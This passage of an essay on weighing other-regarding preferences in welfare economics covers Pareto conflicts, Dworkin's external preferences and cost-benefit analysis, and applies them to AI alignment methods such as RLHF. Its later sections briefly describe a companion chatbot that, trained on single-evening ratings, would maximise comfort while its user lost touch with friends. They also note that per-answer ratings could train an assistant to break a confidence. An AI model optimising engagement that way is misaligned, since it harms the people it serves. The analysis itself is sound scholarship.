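A negative weight conflicts with the Pareto principle. Suppose a present would raise Iris's private welfare by 1 and lower each adult's by 0.4. Each adult's utility rises by $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, so all four people want the present. But total private welfare falls by 0.2, so a planner who counts everyone's private welfare equally must oppose it. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* gives a starker case, in which two parents care about their child's welfare as much as their own. They split the cost of a toy that is worth 10 to the child and costs each of them 9. The parents and the child all favour buying it, although it lowers total private welfare by 8.

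Heifetz and colleagues prove that if people's feelings about one another don't amplify one another without limit, some set of positive weights on their utilities gives everyone's private welfare a positive weight in the total. So a planner can respect the Pareto principle without ignoring anybody. But the weights on private welfare may have to be unequal. If all four utilities have positive weights, Iris's private welfare must count for more than one and a half times as much as the average adult's.

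### Is it really double counting?

The planner therefore has to choose between weighting each person's private welfare equally and agreeing with everyone's actual preferences. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes the economists Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness in support of the second option. They think it makes little sense to compute the best policies as if people cared only about their own consumption. Economics is supposed to respect people's preferences, and many of those are about other people.

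Whether this counts Ben's welfare twice depends on what Ana's utility measures. If his recovery from an illness makes her happier, his health and her happiness are separate benefits, and both belong in the total. But if her utility reflects only her wish that he recover for his own sake, treating the fulfillment of that wish as a benefit to her counts his recovery twice.

Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson argued in 2009 that satisfying preferences is not the same as welfare. People can be wrong about what is good for them, and they often want things for reasons other than their own good. On this view, preferences are at best evidence of welfare, and reliable evidence only when people are well informed and have their own interests in mind. Derek Parfit gives the example of meeting a stranger with a serious illness and hoping that he recovers. If he does and you never hear of it, your wish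 has come true but your life is no better.

By contrast, Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, thinks that frustrating a person's desire is against her interest even if she never finds out, and even if she is dead. On his view, Ana would harm her late mother by breaking her promise to look after her father. But if people benefit whenever they get what they want all things considered, Ana can't sacrifice her own good by wearing herself out for her father. Hausman and McPherson's view fits her case better.

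Even under their view, the council wouldn't treat Cal equally. If the weights of 0.5 represent real happiness that Ana and Ben get from each other's good fortune, helping Ana still produces twice as much happiness as helping Cal. The council would still give Cal less because he has no friends, even though it wouldn't be counting anything twice.

### Dworkin on external preferences

Ronald Dworkin proposed in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a utilitarian should count only some preferences. He distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. In his example, a white applicant may favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, an external one.

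Dworkin would exclude kind external preferences as well as hostile ones. Otherwise, he argued, a person's chance of getting what he wants would depend partly on the "respect or affection" that others have for him. Cal would be in this position if we counted Ana's wish for Ben to get the last hospital bed. Dworkin's utilitarian will ignore her wish and compare only what the bed would do for Ben and for Cal.

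Dworkin said that counting people's wishes about others' lives is a form of double counting, and H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out is undercounting. Ana may care more about Ben's recovery than her neighbour does about getting a bigger garden, so it seems unfair to count only the neighbour's wish. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it needs to prove. Dworkin later said that he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument, which concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. Utilitarians count everyone's preferences because they hold that people matter equally, so they can't be neutral about a preference that denies this principle.

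That argument doesn't apply to Ana, who can love Ben without believing that he matters more than Cal. Chang therefore argues more broadly that an ideal observer, committed to equal concern for everyone, would disregard any interest based on unequal concern. This argument does apply to Ana's wish about the hospital bed, but it will convince only people who already accept that observer as the ideal.

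Relational preferences are also hard to classify as personal or external. Ana's wish to be the one at Ben's bedside could be about her life or about his. Chang notes that Dworkin doesn't specify what counts as a "good" that a person enjoys. If a person's goods include having other people fare as she would like, every external preference becomes personal. If they include only her own physical and sensory experiences, they leave out most of what Ana values in the friendship.

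Dworkin would go further and exclude preferences about a person's own life that depend on her moral views or her concern for others, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that other people can have more. Chang objects that a planner would then have to treat behaviour based on these preferences as a distortion. If environmentalists found recycling worthwhile because of their convictions, the planner would ignore that benefit and look for ways to make them recycle less. By the same reasoning, the planner would conclude that Ana was mistaken to spend her Saturdays with her father instead of at the beach.

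Chang proposes counting what people want for their own lives, whatever their reasons, and ignoring what they want the authorities to do to others. The hospital should then count Ana's wish to see Ben when it sets visiting hours, but ignore her wish that he go ahead of Cal when it allocates beds. This seems the most workable version of Dworkin's idea, and it leaves more room for relationships than Dworkin's own version does.

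### Malice and laundered preferences

The case for excluding some preferences is clearest when people wish others harm. Suppose ten neighbours dislike Cal so much that each gives Cal's private welfare a weight of −0.2. A benefit of 1 to Cal lowers their combined utility by 2, so total utility falls by 1. To maximise total utility, the council should make Cal's life worse if it can do so for free. Hare thought cases in which hatred outweighs the victims' suffering were too fantastic to worry about. Chang answers that even mild hatred will outweigh the suffering of a small minority if enough people share it.

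Harsanyi at first excluded only antisocial preferences, those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thinks our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. People with such feelings remain members of the moral community, but their hostile preferences don't count. With the neighbours' dislike removed, Cal is back to 1, but Ana still has her 2. By 1988, Harsanyi had come to agree with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

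*Laundering preferences* (Goodin 1986) starts from a similar problem. If a planner looks only at amounts of utility, feeding a starving man is no different from indulging his sadism. Goodin proposes "input filters" that remove some preferences before they are added up, and he looks for reasons to filter in the process of adding itself. If we combine preferences out of respect for the people who hold them, we can hardly count a preference that some of those people deserve no respect. This plainly rules out contempt, but it is less clear that it rules out Ana's love for Ben, which is compatible with respecting Cal.

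One compromise lets concern for others influence the total without being added to it. In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, the social ranking combines how well people do by their self-regarding preferences, and their preferences about one another only help to set the weights. The result still depends on how the weights are set, and Cal loses out again if being loved raises a person's weight.

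Once a planner removes external preferences from the total, Ana and Ben's friendship counts only as a source of private welfare. Their evenings together and the comfort each takes in the other's company still count. Ana's loyalty counts only to the extent that acting on it makes her own life better, and what she wants for Ben's sake doesn't count at all.

### When everyone agrees

Laundering preferences also brings back the conflict over Iris's present, which all four people want even though it lowers total private welfare. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that any measure of social welfare that depends on something other than people's utilities will sometimes favour a policy that everyone opposes. They conclude that policymakers should consider only utilities.

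Chang replies that a theory can have several principles and put the Pareto principle first. If everyone wants the present, the planner allows it. The laundered total matters only when people disagree, as they do about the hospital bed. A planner who applied this rule to each pair of options separately could rank them in a cycle, but Chang describes rankings that remain complete and transitive.

The drawback is that small changes can matter a great deal. Suppose the present lowers Hugo's private welfare by 0.51 instead of 0.4. He is now very slightly against it, so the planner goes by total private welfare, which falls by 0.31, and rejects the present. At 0.49, all four would still have been in favour. Chang accepts that such rankings violate conditions that theorists sometimes impose, but thinks them too strict.

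### Paying for other people's safety

Governments face the same choice when they decide how much to spend on guard rails or cleaner water. Cost-benefit analysts often ask people what they would pay for such things. In a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, Kip Viscusi and colleagues found that people would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. If analysts include this concern for others, many more safety projects will look worthwhile.

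Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, explains why relational preferences usually shouldn't be added up. Alice and Bob live together but keep separate budgets. For an extra 250 dollars a month, they could rent a flat with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each would pay 100 dollars for their own room and 50 for the other to have one. The benefits seem to add up to 300 dollars, which suggests they should move. But if they split the extra rent, each pays 125 dollars for a room worth 100 to them, and so loses 25. Each also minds the other's loss half as much as their own, which brings the loss to 37.50 dollars each.

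The mistake was to count the pleasure each takes in the other's room but not the regret each feels about the other's rent. When both are counted, the two should move only if the extra rent is below 200 dollars, the sum of what each room is worth to the person using it. In the published version, Bergstrom (2006) concludes that analysts should add up private valuations if people who care about others respect those others' own preferences.

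A project that passes the private test can always make everyone better off if its costs are divided suitably, but so can some projects that fail the test. The toy that costs two parents 9 each and is worth 10 to their child is one example. If these numbers are dollars, the parents could do better by giving the child the 18 dollars, which would leave each of them ahead by 9 instead of 1. When everyone could gain from transfers of money alone, even a wasteful project can look like an improvement. Bergstrom proves that if no such transfers remain, and under some technical assumptions, expanding a public service can benefit everyone only if its marginal private benefits at least cover its marginal cost.

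The result changes if people care about one another's safety but not about one another's money. *Altruism and the value of other people's safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) shows that analysts should count what people would pay for others' safety in full only if their concern is of exactly this kind. Suppose Alice and Bob are considering a fire alarm, with the same numbers as before. Each would pay 100 dollars for their own protection and 50 for the other's, and the alarm would cost them 125 each. If neither minds what the other pays, both gain 25 dollars by buying it.

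*The Value of Human Life* uses such safety-focused altruism to argue that government agencies are wrong to leave out what people would pay to protect others. The motive is familiar in families. Ana might insist that her father have a stairlift when he would rather spend the money on whisky. But if the council counts her wish in full, it values his safety more highly than he does because of a preference that ignores most of what he cares about. He might reasonably object to giving up whisky because his daughter is worried about him.

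The debate also depends on what researchers ask in surveys. Bergstrom suggests asking people what they would pay for the benefits they themselves receive, ignoring any benefits to others. This works well for a water filter but less well for a village hall, which Ana would enjoy only if Ben and her neighbours came and enjoyed it too. She can say what a lively hall is worth to her, but she can't ignore everyone else's enjoyment, because her own benefit depends on it. Surveys about wildlife have a related problem. When researchers asked people why they would pay to restore animal populations, about 40 per cent said they wanted to do their fair share, which expresses an attitude to a common effort rather than what the animals are worth to them.

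### Valuing relationships directly

Instead of relying on people's preferences about one another, a planner could add relationships to the social ranking as a separate item:

$$W = \sum_i x_i + kR,$$

where $R$ measures the state of people's relationships and $k$ is how much they matter. This could help Cal. If $R$ gave more credit for a person's first friendship than for her tenth, the council would have a reason to find him company before it organized another party for Ana.

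This causes a problem when people want to end their relationships. Suppose a husband and wife would each be better off by 1 if they separated, and the planner values their marriage at 5. The separation then scores $2 - 5 = -3$, so the planner opposes it even though both of them want it. Chang's rule would let them separate. But if she would gain 3 by leaving and he would lose 2, they disagree, and subtracting 5 for the marriage turns a total of +1 into −4. A ranking like this would favor whichever partner wanted the marriage to continue.

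It would also allow the planner to break up one good friendship to create two. Metz avoids this because he asks institutions to honour the capacity for communion rather than promote it. His relational economics is therefore closer to a set of requirements on firms and governments than to a formula for adding things up.

Some of these requirements concern work. A firm that has had a long bond with its employees should not replace them with machines merely to make somewhat more profit, though it may if it would otherwise fail. Banks could work more like South African *stokvels*, in which people pool their savings and lend them out at little or no interest. Coffee farmers have some reason to supply their compatriots, with whom they have ties, before exporting.

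Metz models the distribution of wealth on the family. If one child has a gift for the piano and another has a disability, the parents should give each somewhat more than an equal share, but not most of what they have. A utilitarian would give the next hour or dollar to whichever child would gain most from it, and someone who put the worst-off first might give nearly everything to the disabled child. Metz suggests that nations could follow the family's example. He also thinks it may be worth reducing inequality even if the poorest end up with somewhat less money, because great inequality sets people apart and lets the rich dominate the poor.

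Metz's view differs most from a sum of relational preferences in how it treats people with no close ties. In that sum, Cal gets less because nobody loves him. Metz would spend money on neighbourhood parks, family therapy, shelters for women leaving violent men, and housing built around shared courtyards, which help people form good relationships or escape bad ones. He recalls an elderly woman who told him that the problem with being poor was having nothing to give to others. An income that let her buy presents for her grandchildren would address that problem better than a food parcel of the same value.

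Cal could still lose out in other ways. If firms protect their existing workers and farmers favour their regular customers, a newcomer with no connections will find it harder to get a job or a good price. Metz still grants the newcomer a claim to some help, but he gives no rule for how far a firm may favour its own workers before it wrongs outsiders. The family model doesn't supply one, since families have few outsiders to consider.

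Many of Metz's policies would also do well if we simply added up private welfare. Shelters prevent a great deal of suffering, and people who use parks presumably enjoy them. To tell the two approaches apart, suppose a factory replaced its workers with machines but kept paying them. Metz thinks the workers would still lose something, because working is a way to help others, and a planner who counted only income would miss that loss. But if the workers understood this and still preferred to stay at home, Metz would have to say either that they were wrong about what is worth having or that their preference settles the matter.

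## What does the dispute change in AI alignment?

AI developers can train a system to give people what they prefer or to meet some standard of what people owe one another, a choice much like the one Metz leaves open. The most common training methods officially do the first.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the AI system to produce high-scoring answers. They usually assume that a rater picks answer $A$ over answer $B$ with probability

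$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}},$$

where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores. If raters pick $A$ four times out of five, its score should be about 1.4 points higher than $B$'s. Like the numbers for Ana's Saturdays, the scores represent a ranking without the reasons for it. A later method, direct preference optimization, does without the separate reward model but learns from the same kind of comparison.

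Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the thinking behind these methods "preferentist". On this view, preferences adequately represent human values, rational agents maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and an aligned AI system satisfies the preferences of whoever it serves. If it serves many people, it should maximize a weighted sum of their preferences, a rule some researchers defend with Harsanyi's theorem.

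### How common is the assumption?

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers to find out what alignment researchers mean by "values". They started from four influential papers on training with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those that dealt seriously with value alignment. At least two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it treated values as preferences or as principles.

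The review found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent of the papers and principles did in 9 per cent, while 87 per cent relied on some form of utility maximization. Only 3 per cent gave a "thick" description, one that places values in the social life of the people who hold them.

The choice of starting papers probably raised the figures for preferences, because researchers who cite work on human comparisons are likely to use comparisons themselves. Smart and colleagues' finding that most papers looked for values in individuals instead of groups matters most for relationships, but it is also the least reliable. The readers agreed on this question only 61 per cent of the time, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.03, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

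Smart and colleagues also argue that adopting preference optimization commits a person to believing that values are individual, static and reducible to a single dimension. That goes too far, since a utility function can include the state of a friendship as an input, and developers can update the function when people change. The review's evidence that alignment researchers seldom ask what preferences are about is stronger than its evidence that their mathematics excludes relationships.

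### Preferences without other people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that most alignment methods treat preferences as asocial, as if what Ana wants had nothing to do with other people's preferences or her society's norms. A parent's concern for a child, for example, is part of what the parent wants, though they accept that some social influence is superficial, as when someone follows a custom because it is convenient. An assistant that booked Ana a weekend at the beach because she enjoys it more than her father's kitchen would be wrong about what she wants.

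One repair is to model Ana's preferences with interdependent, or recursive, utilities, in which her utility depends partly on other people's. An AI assistant can then try to infer from her behavior how much weight she gives each person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because the assistant still takes those weights as given. If Ana's family had raised her to serve her brothers, the assistant would infer that she cared a great deal about their comfort and help her serve them more efficiently. If she ranked things differently after an evening with Ben, it would have two rankings and no basis for choosing between them.

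Their alternative is to align each AI system with the norms that suit its social role. A general-purpose assistant would be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit it might be wrong about what Ana wants. If she couldn't compare a job abroad with her weekly visits, it would help her think about the choice without pretending to know the answer. It would leave her free to change her values and refuse to harm other people for her.

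Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and someone who marks down a cruel message to Ana's father is not expressing a wish about her own life. The raters' comparisons are then evidence about a standard, which is the real target of alignment.

A defender of preferences could reply that the rater still prefers the kinder message, all things considered. But the two descriptions differ over what counts as a mistake. If the target is what raters prefer, a large majority can be wrong only through carelessness or ignorance of the facts. If the target is harmlessness, a majority may also be wrong because they fail to recognize an insult, so developers should give more weight to the people it insults. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people a harm would affect most.

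### Russell on altruism, malice and envy

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the best-known defender of aligning AI with human preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. He does not expect everyone to want the same things. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that nobody he knows in alignment thinks there is a single universal set of values to put in a machine.

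Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Russell among those who target self-regarding preferences, but this isn't quite fair. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he counts everything a person might care about as part of her preferences and discusses altruism at length. He models it as a weight she gives to another person's well-being, which is negative if she is malicious, and he is sympathetic to Harsanyi's proposal to leave out malicious preferences when adding up people's preferences.

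Envy is harder to remove. Suppose Ana cares about Ben with a weight of $c$ but also minds, with a weight of $e$, how far his well-being exceeds hers. Her utility is

$$U_A = x_A + c\,x_B - e\,(x_B - x_A) = (1+e)\,x_A + (c-e)\,x_B.$$

Russell points out that envy has the same mathematical effect as malice, because it reduces the weight on the other person's well-being. If $c = 0.5$ and $e = 0.2$, Ana gives her own well-being a weight of 1.2 and Ben's a weight of 0.3. Only the ratio affects her choices, so she will choose as someone without envy would who gave her own well-being a weight of 1 and Ben's a weight of 0.25. A machine that learned from her choices alone couldn't remove the envy, because those choices don't reveal it. It would also need information about why she made them.

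Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* considers the cruder safeguard of filtering out human feedback that might favour spite before training. This could help with open malice, but it would probably miss Ana's envy, which never makes her choose to hurt Ben.

### Metz on machines that maximize utility

In a chapter of *African Values, Ethics, and Technology*, edited by Okyere-Manu (2021), Metz gives four objections to machines that maximize utility. By utility he means people's subjective well-being, added up with everyone counting equally. Most AI systems that learn from comparisons have a different target, so it matters which of his objections also apply to them.

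The first concerns dignity. A self-driving car has two critically injured passengers and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. Killing the pedestrian would maximize utility, but Metz thinks the car should respect the pedestrian's right to life. The second concerns the rights of groups. If foreign powers enslaved a small people to mine minerals, and enough customers abroad benefited, a weapon that maximized utility would fight for the enslavers.

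Metz's third objection is that family should come first. A household robot should save its owner's mother before a visitor, even if the visitor is younger and healthier. Similarly, he argues, if a doctor programs a robot to nurse a patient she has treated for years, it shouldn't abandon him whenever another doctor's patient has slightly greater needs. The last objection is that people are allowed to sacrifice themselves. A parent may set a care robot to rescue a sick child first in a fire, even if rescuing the parent would produce more total utility.

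A robot that followed its owner's all-things-considered preferences would pass the last test, because the parent who owns it wants it to save the child. It would also save the mother first if her family wanted that. These two objections therefore count against summing everyone's welfare more than against serving one person's preferences. The first two objections apply to both approaches, since an owner might want the car to run over the pedestrian.

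According to a note to the chapter, the objections also apply to theories with a more objective account of what is good, at least if those theories are neutral between agents. This does not cover agent-relative rankings, which can account for the case of the car. Suppose each death counts for −1 and each killing by the car for a further −2. Running over the pedestrian then scores −3 and letting the two injured passengers die scores −2, so the car should stop. Metz accepts that a car that must hit either one pedestrian or two should hit one, and the same ranking agrees, by −3 to −6. With four injured passengers, the ranking would favor killing the pedestrian. Metz might accept that too, since he says only that rights hold against a "marginally greater" good.

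An agent-relative ranking for a machine also has to specify whose point of view it takes. Metz treats machines as tools of the people who design them, but in a household robot's ranking, "my mother" has to mean the user's mother, not the designer's. If two doctors share the nursing robot, each doctor's ranking puts a different patient first, and neither ranking can settle which patient the robot should help.

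### Richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) concedes that preferences can technically represent much of social life, through concern for others or utility functions attached to roles, but objects that a preference ranking leaves out what acts mean. For example, clapping is how people in an audience express appreciation, and a preference for clapping over silence doesn't include that fact.

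They also think aligning an AI system with its user isn't enough if the institutions around it have other goals. A person's wish for real connection becomes engagement figures for a recommendation system, daily active users for the company, and quarterly revenue for its investors. If a company earned more the longer Ana's father talked to its chatbot, it would have little reason to build one that encouraged him to ring his old friends. "Full-stack alignment" means jointly aligning the system and these institutions with what people value.

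Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another. One existing method, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, uses a chatbot to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer, such as whether the words were kind, and the method doesn't record whether they are for or against abortion.

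If an interviewer asked Ana about her father, she might say that she listens for whether he is ashamed to ask for help. An assistant could use this in situations she had never ranked, so a thick model is better than a bare ranking for explanation and guidance. But someone still has to decide what counts as a value. If Ana also worries about what the neighbours think, the interviewer needs a way to tell whether that is one of her values or a pressure she would be glad to escape. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

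### Can people compare whole relationships?

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that "relational obligations are not preferences". The claim concerns the bonds people form with companion chatbots, not duties between people. In February 2023, the company behind one such chatbot, Replika, removed its romantic conversation without warning. Users grieved, and the share of posts on their forum about mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent.

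On one view, a preference is what a user would choose if asked, but a system's design can create an obligation that nobody chose. If a company builds a companion that lonely people come to depend on, it may owe them a warning before changing the companion, even if it would rather not give one. This view is right about where the obligation comes from. But people can still rank a careful change above a sudden one, so a utility function can represent the obligation even if it doesn't explain it.

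Pasandi and Pasandi also argue that training on pairs of answers misses harm that builds up over months, and conclude, "No preference pair captures this." Suppose a chatbot can either comfort Ana's father each evening or comfort him a little less and encourage him to ring a friend. Raters who see one evening at a time might score these answers 1 and 0.8. Over 180 evenings, the scores would add up to 180 for comfort alone and 144 for encouragement, so a system trained to maximize the total would choose comfort alone every time, while he lost touch with everyone else.

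But people could compare summaries of long periods instead of single answers, and they could prefer six months of encouragement to six months of comfort. In the 2017 experiments that popularized training on human comparisons, people judged short clips of behaviour rather than isolated movements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a reward for each moment can't always express a preference about a longer period, and they recommend models that keep track of what has already happened. So a preference pair can capture the harm if each option is a whole history.

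Comparing whole histories of a relationship is difficult in practice. With two possible answers each evening, a month has more than a billion possible histories, and a rater can't live through even two of them. A summary helps only if its author already knows what matters in a friendship. It is also unclear who should compare the histories. After six months of constant comfort, Ana's father might sincerely prefer the chatbot to his friends, though the idea would have horrified him at the start.

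### A fall in the kitchen

Suppose Ana and her father share an assistant that orders his groceries, keeps both their calendars and can hear what happens in his kitchen. One morning he slips, bruises his hip and asks the assistant not to tell Ana.

If it tells Ana about the fall, he will be safer, which is worth 2 to him, but he will lose some independence, which is a loss of 5 to him. Knowing about the fall is worth 2 to Ana, because she can plan around it. She also cares about him, and we can compare two forms of that concern. In one, she gives full weight to his safety but none to his independence. In the other, she gives full weight to both. The table shows how much better or worse it is to tell her than to keep quiet.

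| What the assistant maximizes | Ana cares about his safety only | Ana cares about everything that matters to him |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 2 + 2 = 4, so tell her | 2 − 3 = −1, so keep quiet |
| The sum of both utilities | 4 − 3 = 1, so tell her | −1 − 3 = −4, so keep quiet |
| The sum of their private welfare | 2 − 3 = −1, so keep quiet | 2 − 3 = −1, so keep quiet |

If Ana cares only about her father's safety, adding her concern to the total overrules him, as with the stairlift he didn't want. The assistant therefore has to know what kind of concern she has, and its developers have to decide whether that concern should count at all.

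None of these calculations includes the fact that he asked. A developer could subtract something for breaking a confidence, but the right amount depends on what the assistant is supposed to be. A doctor would normally keep the secret. A carer hired by the family to watch over him might have to report the fall. A friend would probably say nothing to Ana but urge him to tell her himself. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, makes a similar point about hospitals. Nurses may emphasize holistic care and physicians accurate diagnosis, and pooling their preferences could hide that difference.

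Suppose the assistant's norm is to keep each person's confidences unless someone is in serious danger, and never to lie to either of them. The assistant would keep quiet about the bruise and encourage him to tell Ana, but it would call an ambulance if he couldn't get up. Only he could release it from the confidence, however much Ana wanted to know.

If she asks whether he has fallen, the assistant can't say no. It has to refuse to answer every time, even on days when he hasn't fallen, because refusing only when he has would give him away. A rater who saw only one day without a fall might mark the refusal down as unhelpful, so comparisons of single answers could easily train the assistant to break the norm.

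### Who chooses the norm?

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should always ask *for whom* a system is aligned. An assistant that kept the secret could be perfectly aligned for Ana's father but badly aligned for Ana. LaCroix concludes that engineering alone can't solve such conflicts, and that the people affected need ways to challenge how a system works.

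Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have those people negotiate the norms. Suppose Ana and her father discuss three rules before they install the assistant, and each rates having no assistant at 0. Reporting every fall is worth 6 to her and −2 to him. Reporting none is worth −1 to her and 5 to him. Reporting only falls that need a doctor is worth 4 to her and 3 to him, so it is the only rule both would accept.

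They chose this rule because of their preferences, so the role norm hasn't replaced preferences altogether. But their preferences now count when they choose the rule rather than when the assistant applies it. On the morning of the fall, the assistant follows the rule without considering how much Ana would like to know, much as a person keeps a promise after the reasons for making it have weakened.

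An agreement also depends on what happens without one. If Ana's father's only alternative to the assistant were a care home, which he rated at −8, he would accept a rule requiring every fall to be reported, and Ana could insist on it. He would dislike the rule as much as before but be less able to refuse it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a fair agreement may require a fair starting point, or reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. The two sets of preferences don't determine what is fair or reasonable, so someone has to make a moral judgement, and people will disagree about that too.

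They think the disagreement is often manageable. People can each have their own AI system when it barely affects anyone else. They can also agree on a few rules more easily than on a single scale for all their values. Ana's father could have his own assistant that kept his secrets. This would work if he were hiding bruises, but not if he were hiding that he kept leaving the gas on in a block of flats.

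Developers also can't just copy the rules that people already follow. A neighbour who keeps quiet about the man's fall has probably seen only one, but the assistant hears every stumble and could notice that he was falling more often. The assistant might therefore be negligent if it followed a rule that is kind in a neighbour. Writing a rule down doesn't settle how to apply it, either. Edelman and colleagues describe a system that has been instructed to be helpful. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, it could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and each could count as helping.

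Developers would then have to check that the assistant follows the rule. Li describes a 2025 study in which Khan and colleagues found that surveys of language models' cultural values often fail basic tests of stability, so apparent alignment can be a product of how researchers ask the questions. A good test of the shared assistant would vary the wording and run for weeks. It would also reverse the roles, with Ana hiding a fall from her father. If the assistant kept his secret but told him hers, it would be favoring him, whatever rule it appeared to follow before the roles were reversed.
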